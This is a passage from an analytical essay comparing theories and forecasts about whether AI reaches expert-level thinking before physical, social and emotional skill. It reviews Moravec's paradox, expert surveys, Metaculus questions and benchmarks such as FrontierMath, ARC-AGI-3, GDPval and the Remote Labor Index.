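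The theory gives reasons to expect emotional and social skill to be hard for machines. Long before they had language, our ancestors needed to know who was angry and who would help them. Zador notes that human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, and that monkeys raised without seeing a face prefer faces when they first see them.

Erdil doesn't discuss emotion, but he makes an exception for basic communication, which he considers old but little improved by selection. He argues that being good at it brings little advantage in a species whose other members are bad at it. This is plausible for speech, since the first person able to form a complex sentence may have had nobody who could understand it. It is much less plausible for reading other people, because an ape that can tell from another's posture that an attack is coming benefits even if the attacker is trying to hide it.

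Some signals must also have been under strong selection well before humans existed. Zador counts courtship rituals among the complex behaviours that animals are born with, and an animal that misreads them may leave no offspring. Computers exchange data much faster than people do, which Erdil takes as evidence that machines find communication easy, but speed has little to do with choosing the right words for someone whose father has just died.

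Erdil's exception would be better if it separated older emotional and social skills from newer ones. Reading a face, hearing a change of tone and sensing when to stop talking are skills that evolved long ago, so they should be hard for machines. Writing a letter of condolence or making a contract offer should be easier because it relies on language, which is recent. Language also records much of the knowledge behind the older skills, so a model can learn it from descriptions without anything like the brain circuits people use.

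Erdil's early list also includes some tasks that require social ability. He expects AI to take over substantial parts of senior management, at least those that managers can do remotely, because running a large organisation is a new skill that people do badly and with huge variation. He thinks people will keep the jobs themselves, because data is scarce and for legal and social reasons. The theory therefore doesn't put emotional and social ability at a single place in the order. How much either depends on old skills that nobody writes down is an empirical question.

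### Data and feedback

A rival explanation, which doesn't involve evolution, is that how hard a task is for machines depends on whether training data is plentiful, as it is for text but not for touch and force, and whether a computer can check the results. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, adds in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that AI's medical reasoning may be limited, like a doctor's, by how much medical knowledge exists.

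The two explanations often lead to the same prediction. The table applies each of them to six tasks to show where they differ.

| Task | If evolutionary history decides | If data and feedback decide |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | Early, because the skill is new | Early, because a computer can check proofs |
| Arguing a legal case | Early, because the skill is new | Later, because nobody can check arguments quickly |
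| Walking over rough ground | Late, because the skill is old and vital | Fairly early, if a simulator can provide practice and register every fall |
| Unpacking a stranger's shopping | Late, because handling objects is an old skill | Late, because records of touch are scarce and practice is slow |
| Comforting someone by letter | Unclear, because the insight is old but writing is new | In between, because examples are plentiful but success is hard to score |
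| Comforting someone in the same room | Late, because reading faces and voices is old | Late, because examples are scarce and success is hard to score |

Law and walking are the most useful tests because the theories' predictions about them differ. If robots walk reliably over rough ground before AI can argue cases as well as a lawyer, that would favour the explanation based on data and feedback.

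The explanations also differ over how long a gap will last. If robots mainly lack data, a company can collect it, although how much they need is a separate question. Moravec noted in 1998 that every animal has to learn for itself, whereas one robot's learning can be copied to all the others. If the brain's advantage comes from better algorithms, researchers would have to discover comparable ones or make up for worse ones with even more data. Erdil accepts that data can compensate in this way, and his theory uses both data and evolutionary history to explain when a task is automated. The part about data has better support. Figure tested the effect of data directly by comparing two versions of its robot software, although the comparison comes from the company itself. Nobody has tested the effect of evolutionary age in that way.

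### Narayanan's criticism

Narayanan doubts that there is anything for these theories to explain. He says a proper test of the paradox would measure how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, then plot the results, but he sees no obvious way to choose a fair sample. The examples in the table are his.

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright an image is; playing tic-tac-toe | Playing football |
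| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices; spotting hit songs; reading undeciphered scripts |

Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both humans and machines, because a programmer can deal with them in an afternoon. They also tend to avoid tasks that are hard for both, because they make no progress on them. Moravec's paradox describes the tasks researchers find interesting, which are hard for only one of the two, such as football for machines and web search for humans.

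Suppose, for example, that out of 100 tasks, 40 are easy for both people and AI, 40 are hard for both, 10 are hard only for people, and 10 are hard only for AI. The correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for AI is then +0.6, so what is hard for people is usually hard for AI too. But anyone who looks only at the 20 tasks on which people and AI differ will find a correlation of −1 and could wrongly conclude that what is hard for people is always easy for AI.

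This objection is strong against the paradox as a general law, but weaker when applied to the narrower question of which milestone comes first. That question specifies the tasks in advance, so leaving out tic-tac-toe doesn't bias the answer. Selection can still mislead if people come to use "expert cognitive work" to mean only the expert tasks that AI does well.

Narayanan also raises a version of this problem. When Moravec called reasoning easy, he had in mind programs such as STRIPS, which worked out how to stack blocks. Such programs succeed where the rules are complete, as in chess, and fail in ordinary situations that require common sense. Common sense is usually listed among the things machines find hard, so open-ended reasoning may not be easy. Narayanan considers expert reasoning in law and scientific research still very much unsolved. If the Navier–Stokes proof holds up, it is a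 serious challenge to this view in mathematics. It is weaker evidence about law, where no program can check each step of an argument.

His last example is computer vision. Seeing is among the oldest and most useful animal skills, so according to the evolutionary theory, it should be among the hardest for machines. Yet computer vision improved suddenly around 2012, soon after researchers began to train neural networks on graphics processors, chips that do many calculations at once. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind those networks in the 1980s, before Moravec published his book. In 2010, an expert would have seen decades of slow progress and no sign of a breakthrough within two years.

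Erdil could reply that vision still came long after arithmetic, as his theory predicts, and that recognising objects in photographs is only a small part of what eyes are for. This would support the order he predicts, but not any forecast of how long the gap between abilities will last. The part of the paradox that still holds is mostly that how hard a task feels to us is poor evidence of how hard it will be for a machine. The evolutionary theory adds a modest reason to expect physical skills to come late, but it can't be used to predict when.

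### Does expert thinking need a body?

All these theories assume that a machine could think like an expert without being able to act in the physical world. Supporters of embodied cognition, the view that thinking depends on having a body, deny this. People learn what "heavy" means by lifting things, and on this view more abstract ideas, such as a heavy responsibility, build on that experience. A system that has only read the word would not fully understand it. If human-level thought needs such experience, AI can't reach expert-level thinking before it has a body.

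Moravec's own account gives this view some support. He wrote that reasoning works only because it rests on much older knowledge of sensing and moving. Narayanan similarly suspects that a machine may not be able to learn abstract reasoning separately from other skills. In 2019 Zador expected that building a machine with the intelligence of a mouse would be the hard part, and that human intelligence might then be only a small step away. Language models instead learned to write essays and computer programs even though nobody had built a machine that could do what a mouse does.

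*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* replies most directly, arguing that a system can be intelligent without any knowledge of the physical world, and that it could in theory learn physical intuition without a body, although a body would make this much easier. Text is a poor way to convey know-how that people find hard to put into words, but a system that also learns from other kinds of signal, such as pictures, can work out meanings from how they relate to one another. It would have grounding, meaning that its words connect to something besides other words, even without a body.

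The first argument works well for pure mathematics but less well for a structural engineer, who has to picture how a beam will bend. The second argument covers the engineer, but it shows only what is possible. The concession that a body helps a great deal also means that physical experience could still speed up expert thinking.

Even if thinking requires a body, AI could still reach expert-level thinking before the embodied milestone, because having a body is a much lower requirement than doing chores as well as an ordinary adult. Stephen Hawking did much of his physics while almost completely paralysed. His case shows that expert thinking can continue without physical skill, though not that physical experience is unnecessary, since he had moved normally as a young man. Similarly, a clumsy robot might gain all the physical experience that legal analysis needs over several years and still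 be unable to fold a towel. To rule out this order, supporters of embodied cognition would have to show that expert thought requires the dexterity of an ordinary adult.

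## Surveys and forecasts of the order

Theories about brains and training data suggest an order but give few dates. Comparing forecasters' dates should show which ability they expect first. The most famous pair of dates is a poor place to start, because both may well describe the same event even though they are 69 years apart.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour are both milestones from a survey that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in October 2023. Its 2,778 respondents had all recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the pooled answers. HLMI arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour arrives when machines can do the same for every occupation.

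| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | 2027 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour (every occupation) | 2037 | 2116 |

These dates are AI researchers' estimates from late 2023. AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Respondents gave an even chance of HLMI by 2042, but reasoning models were only a few months old when they answered, so this estimate also reflects past opinion.

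### Why the two dates are 69 years apart

HLMI, forecast for 2047, and full automation, forecast for 2116, both require capable robots. The definition of HLMI covers "every task", which includes fitting a pipe and bathing a patient, and a machine that could do each of a plumber's tasks could presumably do the plumber's job. The gap between the dates therefore doesn't show that researchers expected thinking machines before capable robots.

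The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes it. They call the gap a framing effect, meaning that a question's wording changes people's answers, to the extent that the two questions describe the same event.

They also consider that respondents may have ignored the definitions and thought of physical work only when asked about occupations. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues omit this suggestion from the later journal version. Two of the survey's other results count against it.

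Before estimating a date for full automation, respondents named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Computer and mathematical jobs got the most answers (91), followed by the sciences (77), healthcare practitioners (56), management (49), and a group covering arts, entertainment, sports and media (39). Neither building nor repair work made the top five. Computer scientists may overestimate how hard their own jobs are to automate, but the respondents who dated full automation to the next century don't seem to have been thinking mainly of physical trades such as plumbing.

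The same kind of gap appears within a single desk job. Respondents gave AI an even chance of carrying out a machine-learning study and writing it up for a leading conference by 2042, but they expected the job of AI researcher to become automatable only after 2050. AI researchers do more than write papers, but very little of their other work is physical labor.

Smaller differences between the questions may have contributed. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the people who estimated when full automation would happen had just considered particular jobs.

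The format of a question also greatly affects the forecast. The researchers gave half the respondents probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other half years and asked for probabilities. The first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away, although the definition was identical.

The method of pooling can also push a date back. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, entering "never" as 100 million years. If a third of respondents think a milestone will never arrive, the average probability can't rise above 67%, and it reaches 50% only when the rest are on average 75% sure. A minority of firm doubters can therefore delay the pooled date by decades. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement.

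### What researchers expected of individual tasks

The survey's individual tasks are more useful, because most of them clearly depend on one ability more than the others. Each of the 39 tasks received about 250 estimates. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year of deciding to try.

The table gives the year by which respondents saw an even chance of success. The 2016 dates and the verdicts come from a 2023 blog post by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, which reviewed the earlier survey. The two columns of dates pool the answers differently, so small differences between them mean little.

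| Task | Main ability | 2016 survey | 2023 survey | Met by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple programs in Python | Cognitive | 2026 | By 2033 | Yes |
| Run a machine-learning study and write the paper | Cognitive | Not asked | 2042 | Not judged |
| Routinely find and prove publishable theorems | Cognitive | 2066 | 2045 | No |
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem | Cognitive | Not asked | 2050 | Not judged |
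| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop worker | Physical | 2022 | By 2033 | No |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | Physical | 2026 | By 2033 | No |
| Outrun the fastest people over 5 km on two legs | Physical | 2026 | By 2033 | No |
| Wire a new house | Physical | Not asked | 2040 | Not judged |
| Handle phone banking as well as human staff | Mainly social | 2022 | By 2033 | No |

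The order in the 2023 column is nearly the opposite of what Moravec's paradox suggests. Respondents expected robots to fold laundry and wire houses before AI could write a good machine-learning paper or prove new theorems. They put the four occupations in a similar order, with retail salesperson first, then truck driver, surgeon and AI researcher.

This order comes largely from the choice of thresholds. The laundry robot has to match a median shop worker, while the mathematical system has to solve a problem that no mathematician has solved. The order changes when the cognitive task is ordinary professional work, since respondents expected AI to build a website that takes payments before it could fold laundry. They expected AI to reach the very top of cognitive work only after it had learned some modest physical skills, which doesn't show that they rejected the paradox.

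Their views of the two kinds of work also changed by different amounts between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT came out in that interval, and it apparently changed researchers' minds about their own jobs but not about robots that handle things. Among respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities, the average date for a 50% chance of automating AI researchers moved about 22 years earlier, and the date for writing a bestseller moved six years earlier. These averages leave out extreme answers. The dates for laundry, LEGO and truck driving each moved by less than a year, which could easily be chance. The 5 km race was an exception among the physical tasks and moved 3.5 years earlier.

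The status of the mathematical problem has changed most since then. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof holds up, AI solved such a problem about 24 years before the survey's even-odds date. However, the survey requires the system to work without further human input, so the proof may not count if the complaint that it took over two mathematicians' unpublished work is true. A single proof would also fall short of the theorem milestone, which requires the machine to choose what to prove and to do so routinely.

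The original forecast date for laundry folding passed more than four years ago. Gobano's towel-folding robot comes close on accuracy but is slower than a human worker, and the survey's standard includes speed. Clothes shops also sell shirts, which are harder to fold than towels.

### Two Metaculus questions

Metaculus is a website where people submit forecasts and update them as news comes in. It has a question on when developers will announce the first "weakly general AI" and another on the first "general AI system". Commentators sometimes treat the gap between the two forecast dates as the delay that robotics adds, since only the second question requires a robot. The main criteria, paraphrased below, include a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation.

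| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a text-based Turing test | Pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioning, using text, images and audio |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Resolve ambiguous pronouns 90% of the time; match a good pupil at the maths section of the SAT, an American school exam | Average 90% on an exam covering dozens of subjects, with at least 75% in each |
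| Other skills | Explore every room of an old Atari game after limited practice | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems |
| Physical work | None | Assemble a detailed model car from its instructions |

In November 2025, the median forecasts were November 2027 for the weak version and June 2033 for the full one, a gap of about 5.6 years. By July 2026, they were August 2028 and October 2032, and the gap had narrowed to 4.2 years.

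Besides the model car, the full version has a much harder Turing test and adds the broad exam and the programming problems. If forecasters think a machine will need until 2031 to fool hostile questioners for two hours, most of the gap is unrelated to robotics. A language model may already be far better at maths than the SAT requires and still fail to qualify for the weak version, because the question limits how many past SAT papers its training data may contain. That restriction would delay the weak version and shrink the gap.

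Something like this may have happened in 2026. The gap shrank by 17 months, but only eight of those came from the date for the full version moving earlier. The other nine came from the date for the weak version moving later, while AI was becoming more capable at nearly everything in that column. The smaller gap therefore doesn't show that forecasters had become much more hopeful about robots.

Building the model car is also a strange test of ordinary physical ability. Many adults would struggle to build a complicated scale model, and a robot that could do it on a clean bench might still be useless in a stranger's kitchen. Even if the car task explained the whole gap, the gap would reflect expectations about fiddly assembly rather than housework.

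According to Grace and colleagues' journal article, the date for the full version also moved. It was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 by 2025, a larger change than the gap itself.

### A panel that leaves physical work out

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in earlier tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the answers from April and May 2026.

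The institute's definition of AGI excludes jobs that are mainly physical. In every other occupation, a commercially available system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

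These dates assume that AGI arrives, so they are earlier than unconditional forecasts would be. An expert who gives an 80% chance to AGI this century, and an even chance of its arriving by 2050 if it arrives at all, is only 40% confident of seeing it by 2050. She is 50% confident overall only when her conditional forecast reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). The median expert's conditional forecast was 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065, so it would reach 62.5% in about 2057. The panel might also not agree until some years after the technology arrives.

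The definition leaves out physical work but still includes jobs that depend on social and emotional skills. Therapists, mediators and sales managers have mainly non-physical jobs, and AI must outperform very good ones to meet the definition. Because the definition covers every such occupation, the forecast date depends on the last one in which AI reaches that level. An expert might expect AI to outperform nearly all lawyers by 2032 and still answer 2050 because of therapists. The forecast therefore combines cognitive, social and some emotional ability, all at a high professional level.

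A comparison with the AI Impacts survey shows how little can be learned by comparing dates from different groups. HLMI includes all physical work, and the researchers surveyed in 2023 put it at 2047. The institute's definition of AGI includes almost none, yet its experts chose 2050, even assuming that AGI comes this century. If robots were the main obstacle and the two groups otherwise agreed, the institute's date should have been much earlier, so the groups evidently disagree about something that affects their dates more than robotics does.

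The institute asked about robotics in a separate wave of questions, so its AGI dates can't show whether the panel expects physical ability to come later. Even its scenarios for general AI progress raise disputes about housework. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objects that the panel's slow-progress scenario takes contested developments for granted. The post cites an expert panel of 2020 and 2021, which estimated that machines could automate 47% of the time spent washing dishes within ten years, but finds the estimate hard to interpret. A dishwasher already does much of the scrubbing, while a robot that clears the table and loads the dishwasher would be a much larger advance.

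Forecasts about physical jobs also depend on how many robots companies can build. On Metaculus' page on employment in those jobs, *Laborers and Movers*, one professional forecaster called humanoid robots experimental because they are slow and expensive, use a lot of energy, and have immature perception and dexterity. Another observed that eliminating seven million jobs would take a great many robots. Someone who forecasts that few movers will lose their jobs by 2030 may therefore still think a robot will be able to carry a sofa by then.

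### How well forecasters have done

By early 2023, enough time had passed to score the 2016 survey's forecasts for 32 narrow tasks. Rethink Priorities used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25. The surveyed researchers scored 0.21. They had expected about nine of the tasks to be feasible by then, and Rethink Priorities' reviewer judged that ten were.

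In one check of the order, the reviewer randomly shuffled the forecasts so that each task had another task's dates, and the score worsened to 0.31. So the researchers knew something about which tasks would come first, although the reviewer did only one shuffle.

The reviewer also thought that AI had progressed faster than expected at writing and coding, and slower at games and robotics. The individual verdicts support the first claim better than the second. AI achieved six tasks well before their even-odds dates, none of them involving a robot: transcribing speech, making video, writing Python, explaining moves in a game, answering open-ended factual questions, and answering questions with no settled answer. Of the nine tasks whose even-odds dates had already passed, five were still unmet: three video-game challenges, phone banking and folding laundry. The other two robot tasks weren't due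 until 2026, so this review's evidence that researchers were too hopeful about robots comes mainly from the laundry task.

The later surveys may have been less accurate. A reader of the review complained that experts in 2022 thought AI was about five years from doing several tasks that ChatGPT could do within months. Grace and colleagues also report that researchers forecast later dates in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks that could be compared, so they were becoming more cautious about particular tasks shortly before chatbots became popular.

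The institute's panel has also underestimated progress on cognitive work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a question from late 2025 about a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert predicted that the best system would solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. As a reader pointed out, the set had only 15 problems, so this meant solving five. That makes the miss less dramatic, but the institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

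Experts were also cautious about famous mathematical problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert saw a 60% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2040. The panel was deeply divided, with forecasts of 81% for the top quarter of experts and 30% for the bottom quarter (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). If mathematicians accept the Navier–Stokes proof, the 60% forecast could still have been reasonable, because an event judged likely by 2040 can happen in 2026. The proof would be stronger evidence against the bottom quarter's forecasts.

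The error may be getting smaller on the institute's software questions. In spring 2026 the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete programming tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed, so progress was ahead of the forecast, but by far less than five years.

Forecasts of AI's social ability have hardly any track record. Phone banking is the AI Impacts task that comes closest to testing it, and it requires the machine to annoy customers no more than human staff do. Rethink Priorities judged in February 2023, about six months after the even-odds date, that AI couldn't yet do this. Much of the work is looking things up, such as how to order a replacement card, so success would be weak evidence of skill at negotiation or persuasion. A Turing test involves more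 social skill, but a machine can pass one by imitating a dull person.

Neither the 39 AI Impacts tasks nor the criteria of the Metaculus pair test emotional ability. The institute has asked about AI and people's emotional lives, but not about how well AI responds to emotion. In its spring survey, 68% of experts expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years, compared with 51% of superforecasters. Wladawsky-Berger reports another LEAP forecast, in which experts expect the share of adults who use AI for companionship to grow from 6% to 15% by 2030 and 30% by 2040. This growth would not necessarily mean that AI understands people better, since they might use a chatbot for company because it is free and available at any hour.

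## Tests of expert cognitive work

AI has already done better on hard exam questions than some forecasts predicted. But answering them is the narrowest form of expert work. Professionals also handle problems they haven't seen before, produce whole documents and designs for clients, and sometimes decide which questions are worth answering. AI tends to do worse on tests that include more of this work.

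### Examination questions

GPQA Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written to be hard to answer with a web search. They come from a larger set that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant subject answered 65% of the larger set correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on each question. By the end of 2025 the leading models were scoring above 90% on the Diamond questions, so the test is no longer much use for telling which of them is best.

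Humanity's Last Exam has about 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, from ancient inscriptions to the anatomy of hummingbirds. The organisers kept only questions that the leading models of the time got wrong, which partly explains the low early scores. On 17 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second on a version called HLE-Diamond. A human baseline for the whole exam would mean little, because hardly anyone is an expert in such different subjects.

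FrontierMath Tier 4 contains research-level mathematics problems that can take specialists weeks to solve. Each has a definite answer, such as a number, that a program can check. When the test appeared in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best system scored about 5%. Epoch AI, which runs the test, later found errors in 42% of the problems across all FrontierMath tiers, and in June 2026 it published a corrected Tier 4 set of 43 problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September (rounded up to 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*). Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning its problems had become too easy to show differences between the best systems.

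The corrections could explain part of that rise, since a system gets no credit for a right answer when the official answer is wrong. But their effect was probably small. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% on the full set would have been about 9% on the rest (5 ÷ 0.58).

A closed question with a checkable answer tests whether a system can get from a well-stated problem to the right result. Fluent writing doesn't help the system, and it can't have memorised the answer if the question has stayed private. But somebody else has already chosen the problem, made sure it has an answer and supplied everything needed to find it. A system may also guess the right number from a pattern in a few simple cases, without producing the proof that a mathematician would still have to write.

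For questions of this kind, AI has reached the expert milestone, at least in mathematics and the natural sciences, where the tests are strongest.

### Unfamiliar problems

High exam scores don't show whether AI can handle a situation unlike anything in its training data. ARC-AGI-3 tests this with small video games without instructions, so the player has to experiment to learn the controls and the goal. People can solve all of the games without specialist knowledge, and an AI system scores well only if it uses few actions compared with them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the highest score among leading models was about 0.5%.

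On 3 September the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, obtained with different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model, carries out its moves and manages the record of what has happened so far. The lower score came from a standard harness that the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. The higher one came from a harness with OpenAI's own features for managing context, the material a model has in front of it when it chooses its next move. Managing context matters in a long game because a player who forgets what a switch did must use more actions to find out again.

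The 62.7% is the fairer figure for comparing Astra with other companies' models. There is a good case for using the 99.9% to compare AI with people, because Burnell and colleagues' principle of testing the whole system with its built-in tools would include the harness. OpenAI quotes the foundation's Greg Kamradt as saying that Astra used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. The 37-point difference still matters to anyone who builds a product on the model, because weaker surrounding software could lose much of the ability measured by the higher score.

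*'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Franzen, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model probably marks the start of AGI, in the economic sense used in the company's charter. The ARC Prize Foundation made no such claim. Solving puzzles that ordinary people can solve is evidence of adaptability, but showing whether AI can do paid work requires testing it on that work.

### Whole pieces of professional work

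OpenAI built GDPval in 2025 to test AI systems on expert cognitive work. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP (Arora 2025, *GDPVAL*). For each task, a professional produces a piece of work, such as a report or a spreadsheet, and an AI system receives the same request and files. Another professional from that occupation then compares the two results without knowing which is which. The AI passes if the judge prefers its work or calls it a tie.

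GPT-4o passed 13.7% of the time, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 reached about 47% in the first published results, and the best model in a later update reached roughly 74%. Passing is easier than it sounds because ties count. If two equally good accountants tied on 20 tasks out of 100 and won 40 each, each would score 60%. A score of 74% is well above that, so the judges tended to prefer the AI's work on these tasks.

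OpenAI now also uses a follow-up, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, though this is OpenAI's internal test of its own product. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ran an adapted version of GDPval in September, GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which means the older model's work should win about 56% of direct comparisons. Astra took 24 turns per task against Sol's 45, so it may have stopped too soon.

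AI scores much lower on the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI developed. The index's 240 projects are jobs that freelancers on the website Upwork had completed, including 3D models, floor plans, animations, audio editing and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three trained evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's. The AI passes if most of them think that its work meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would accept it.

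*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) reported that the best system passed 2.5% of the projects when the index came out in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had raised the record to 15.8%. Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, or about 99 of the 240 projects, in the 10 November ranking given in Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%. Any claim that AI can do almost none of this work is therefore out of date, although even the best system failed more than half the projects.

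Better models account for only part of the improvement. The first systems could spend at most $30 on a project. By July, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* had raised the limit to $150 for Fable 5 and allowed up to 24 hours. The system had more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent criticised each draft. These conditions are fair for testing what a complete AI system can do. But $150 is more than some freelancers charged, so a pass doesn't always mean that the AI would be cheaper.

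In autumn 2025, the best scores were about 47% on GDPval and 2.5% on the index. Windfall Trust's *OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety disagree* attributes the gap partly to the instructions, which are detailed in GDPval but leave a good deal unsaid in the freelance briefs, as clients' requests often do. Working out what a client wants is part of a professional's job, so the vaguer briefs are the better test of whether AI can replace professionals.

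The index also contains a lot of visual work. Scale Labs describes early failures in which a house's design changed from one 3D view to the next. More recently, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. These failures have little in common with bad legal reasoning. Some involve seeing and spatial understanding, which Moravec expected machines to find hard, so a low score on the index doesn't show that AI is equally far behind at law or accounting.

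The bathroom example also shows why the choice of judge matters. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for older models matched that of human judges. The AI judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while human judges passed 6.25% and 8.3%. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to catch the fake picture, and current AI systems are poor at using such software. The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help track progress, but its pass rates didn't show how much of the work was good enough.

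AI also did no worse on the projects that had taken people longer. Current models can finish some long coding jobs in minutes but fail at transcribing music, which a skilled musician does quickly. This is a problem for forecasts based on time horizons, the length of task that AI can complete.

### Open-ended research

Much of research is deciding what to try and when to give up on it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on this using two papers that research teams had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models take on and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model's input no longer resembles the data it was built for.

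An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 was given the central question of each of two papers. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, more money for experiments, and access to the web. The original authors then graded the agent's papers on the conference's scale from 1 to 6, giving the first a 2 and the second a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. People stepped in only to repair a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

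The agents lacked judgement. One planned to explore ideas for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents added caveats to their papers when they should have designed better experiments. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

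Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The standard was also high, since NeurIPS rejects roughly three-quarters of submissions. When it had two committees assess the same papers, the results implied that a second round of reviewing would reject about half of those accepted in the first. A rejection therefore doesn't prove that an agent is worse than the median researcher. The original authors had also spent months on their questions, and no human researcher attempted them in six days for comparison. Still, confident reviewers gave scores of 1 and 2, which are far below what acceptance requires.

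Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Both companies have since released stronger models. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public model with a "high" rating for ability to speed up AI development. That rating is compatible with the experiment, because an agent that does all the engineering could greatly speed up research even if people still choose the questions.

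On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes proof. They include a claimed proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, which, like the Navier–Stokes problem, is a Millennium Prize problem. Many manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, and OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

Someone still has to check that a Lean proof proves what the paper claims, which was the Cambridge team's complaint about Navier–Stokes. A proof can also be correct without being new or interesting, and no program can check for that, so the 722 manuscripts may include far fewer real contributions to mathematics. OpenAI also chose which manuscripts to release, so their number doesn't show how often the model succeeds. If all the proofs are correct, the success rate would be about 72% if the model attempted 1,000 problems,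 but below 1% if it attempted 100,000.

Even so, a few dozen correct and original proofs would be an extraordinary result, and they wouldn't contradict the two rejected papers. A proof checker can show the system where a proof fails, but when an experiment finds nothing, the idea may be wrong or the experiment may have been too small, and the agents were bad at telling which. This fits the theory that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the results. It also means that success in mathematics is weak evidence about most other research. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi relays a claim that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. That would extend the success to a neighbouring field, though again to problems that people had already stated precisely.

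It is therefore contested whether AI has reached expert level in open-ended research. The best evidence that it has comes from the field where work is easiest to check, and companies have already replaced the models that provided the best evidence that it hasn't.

### Dependable work across a profession

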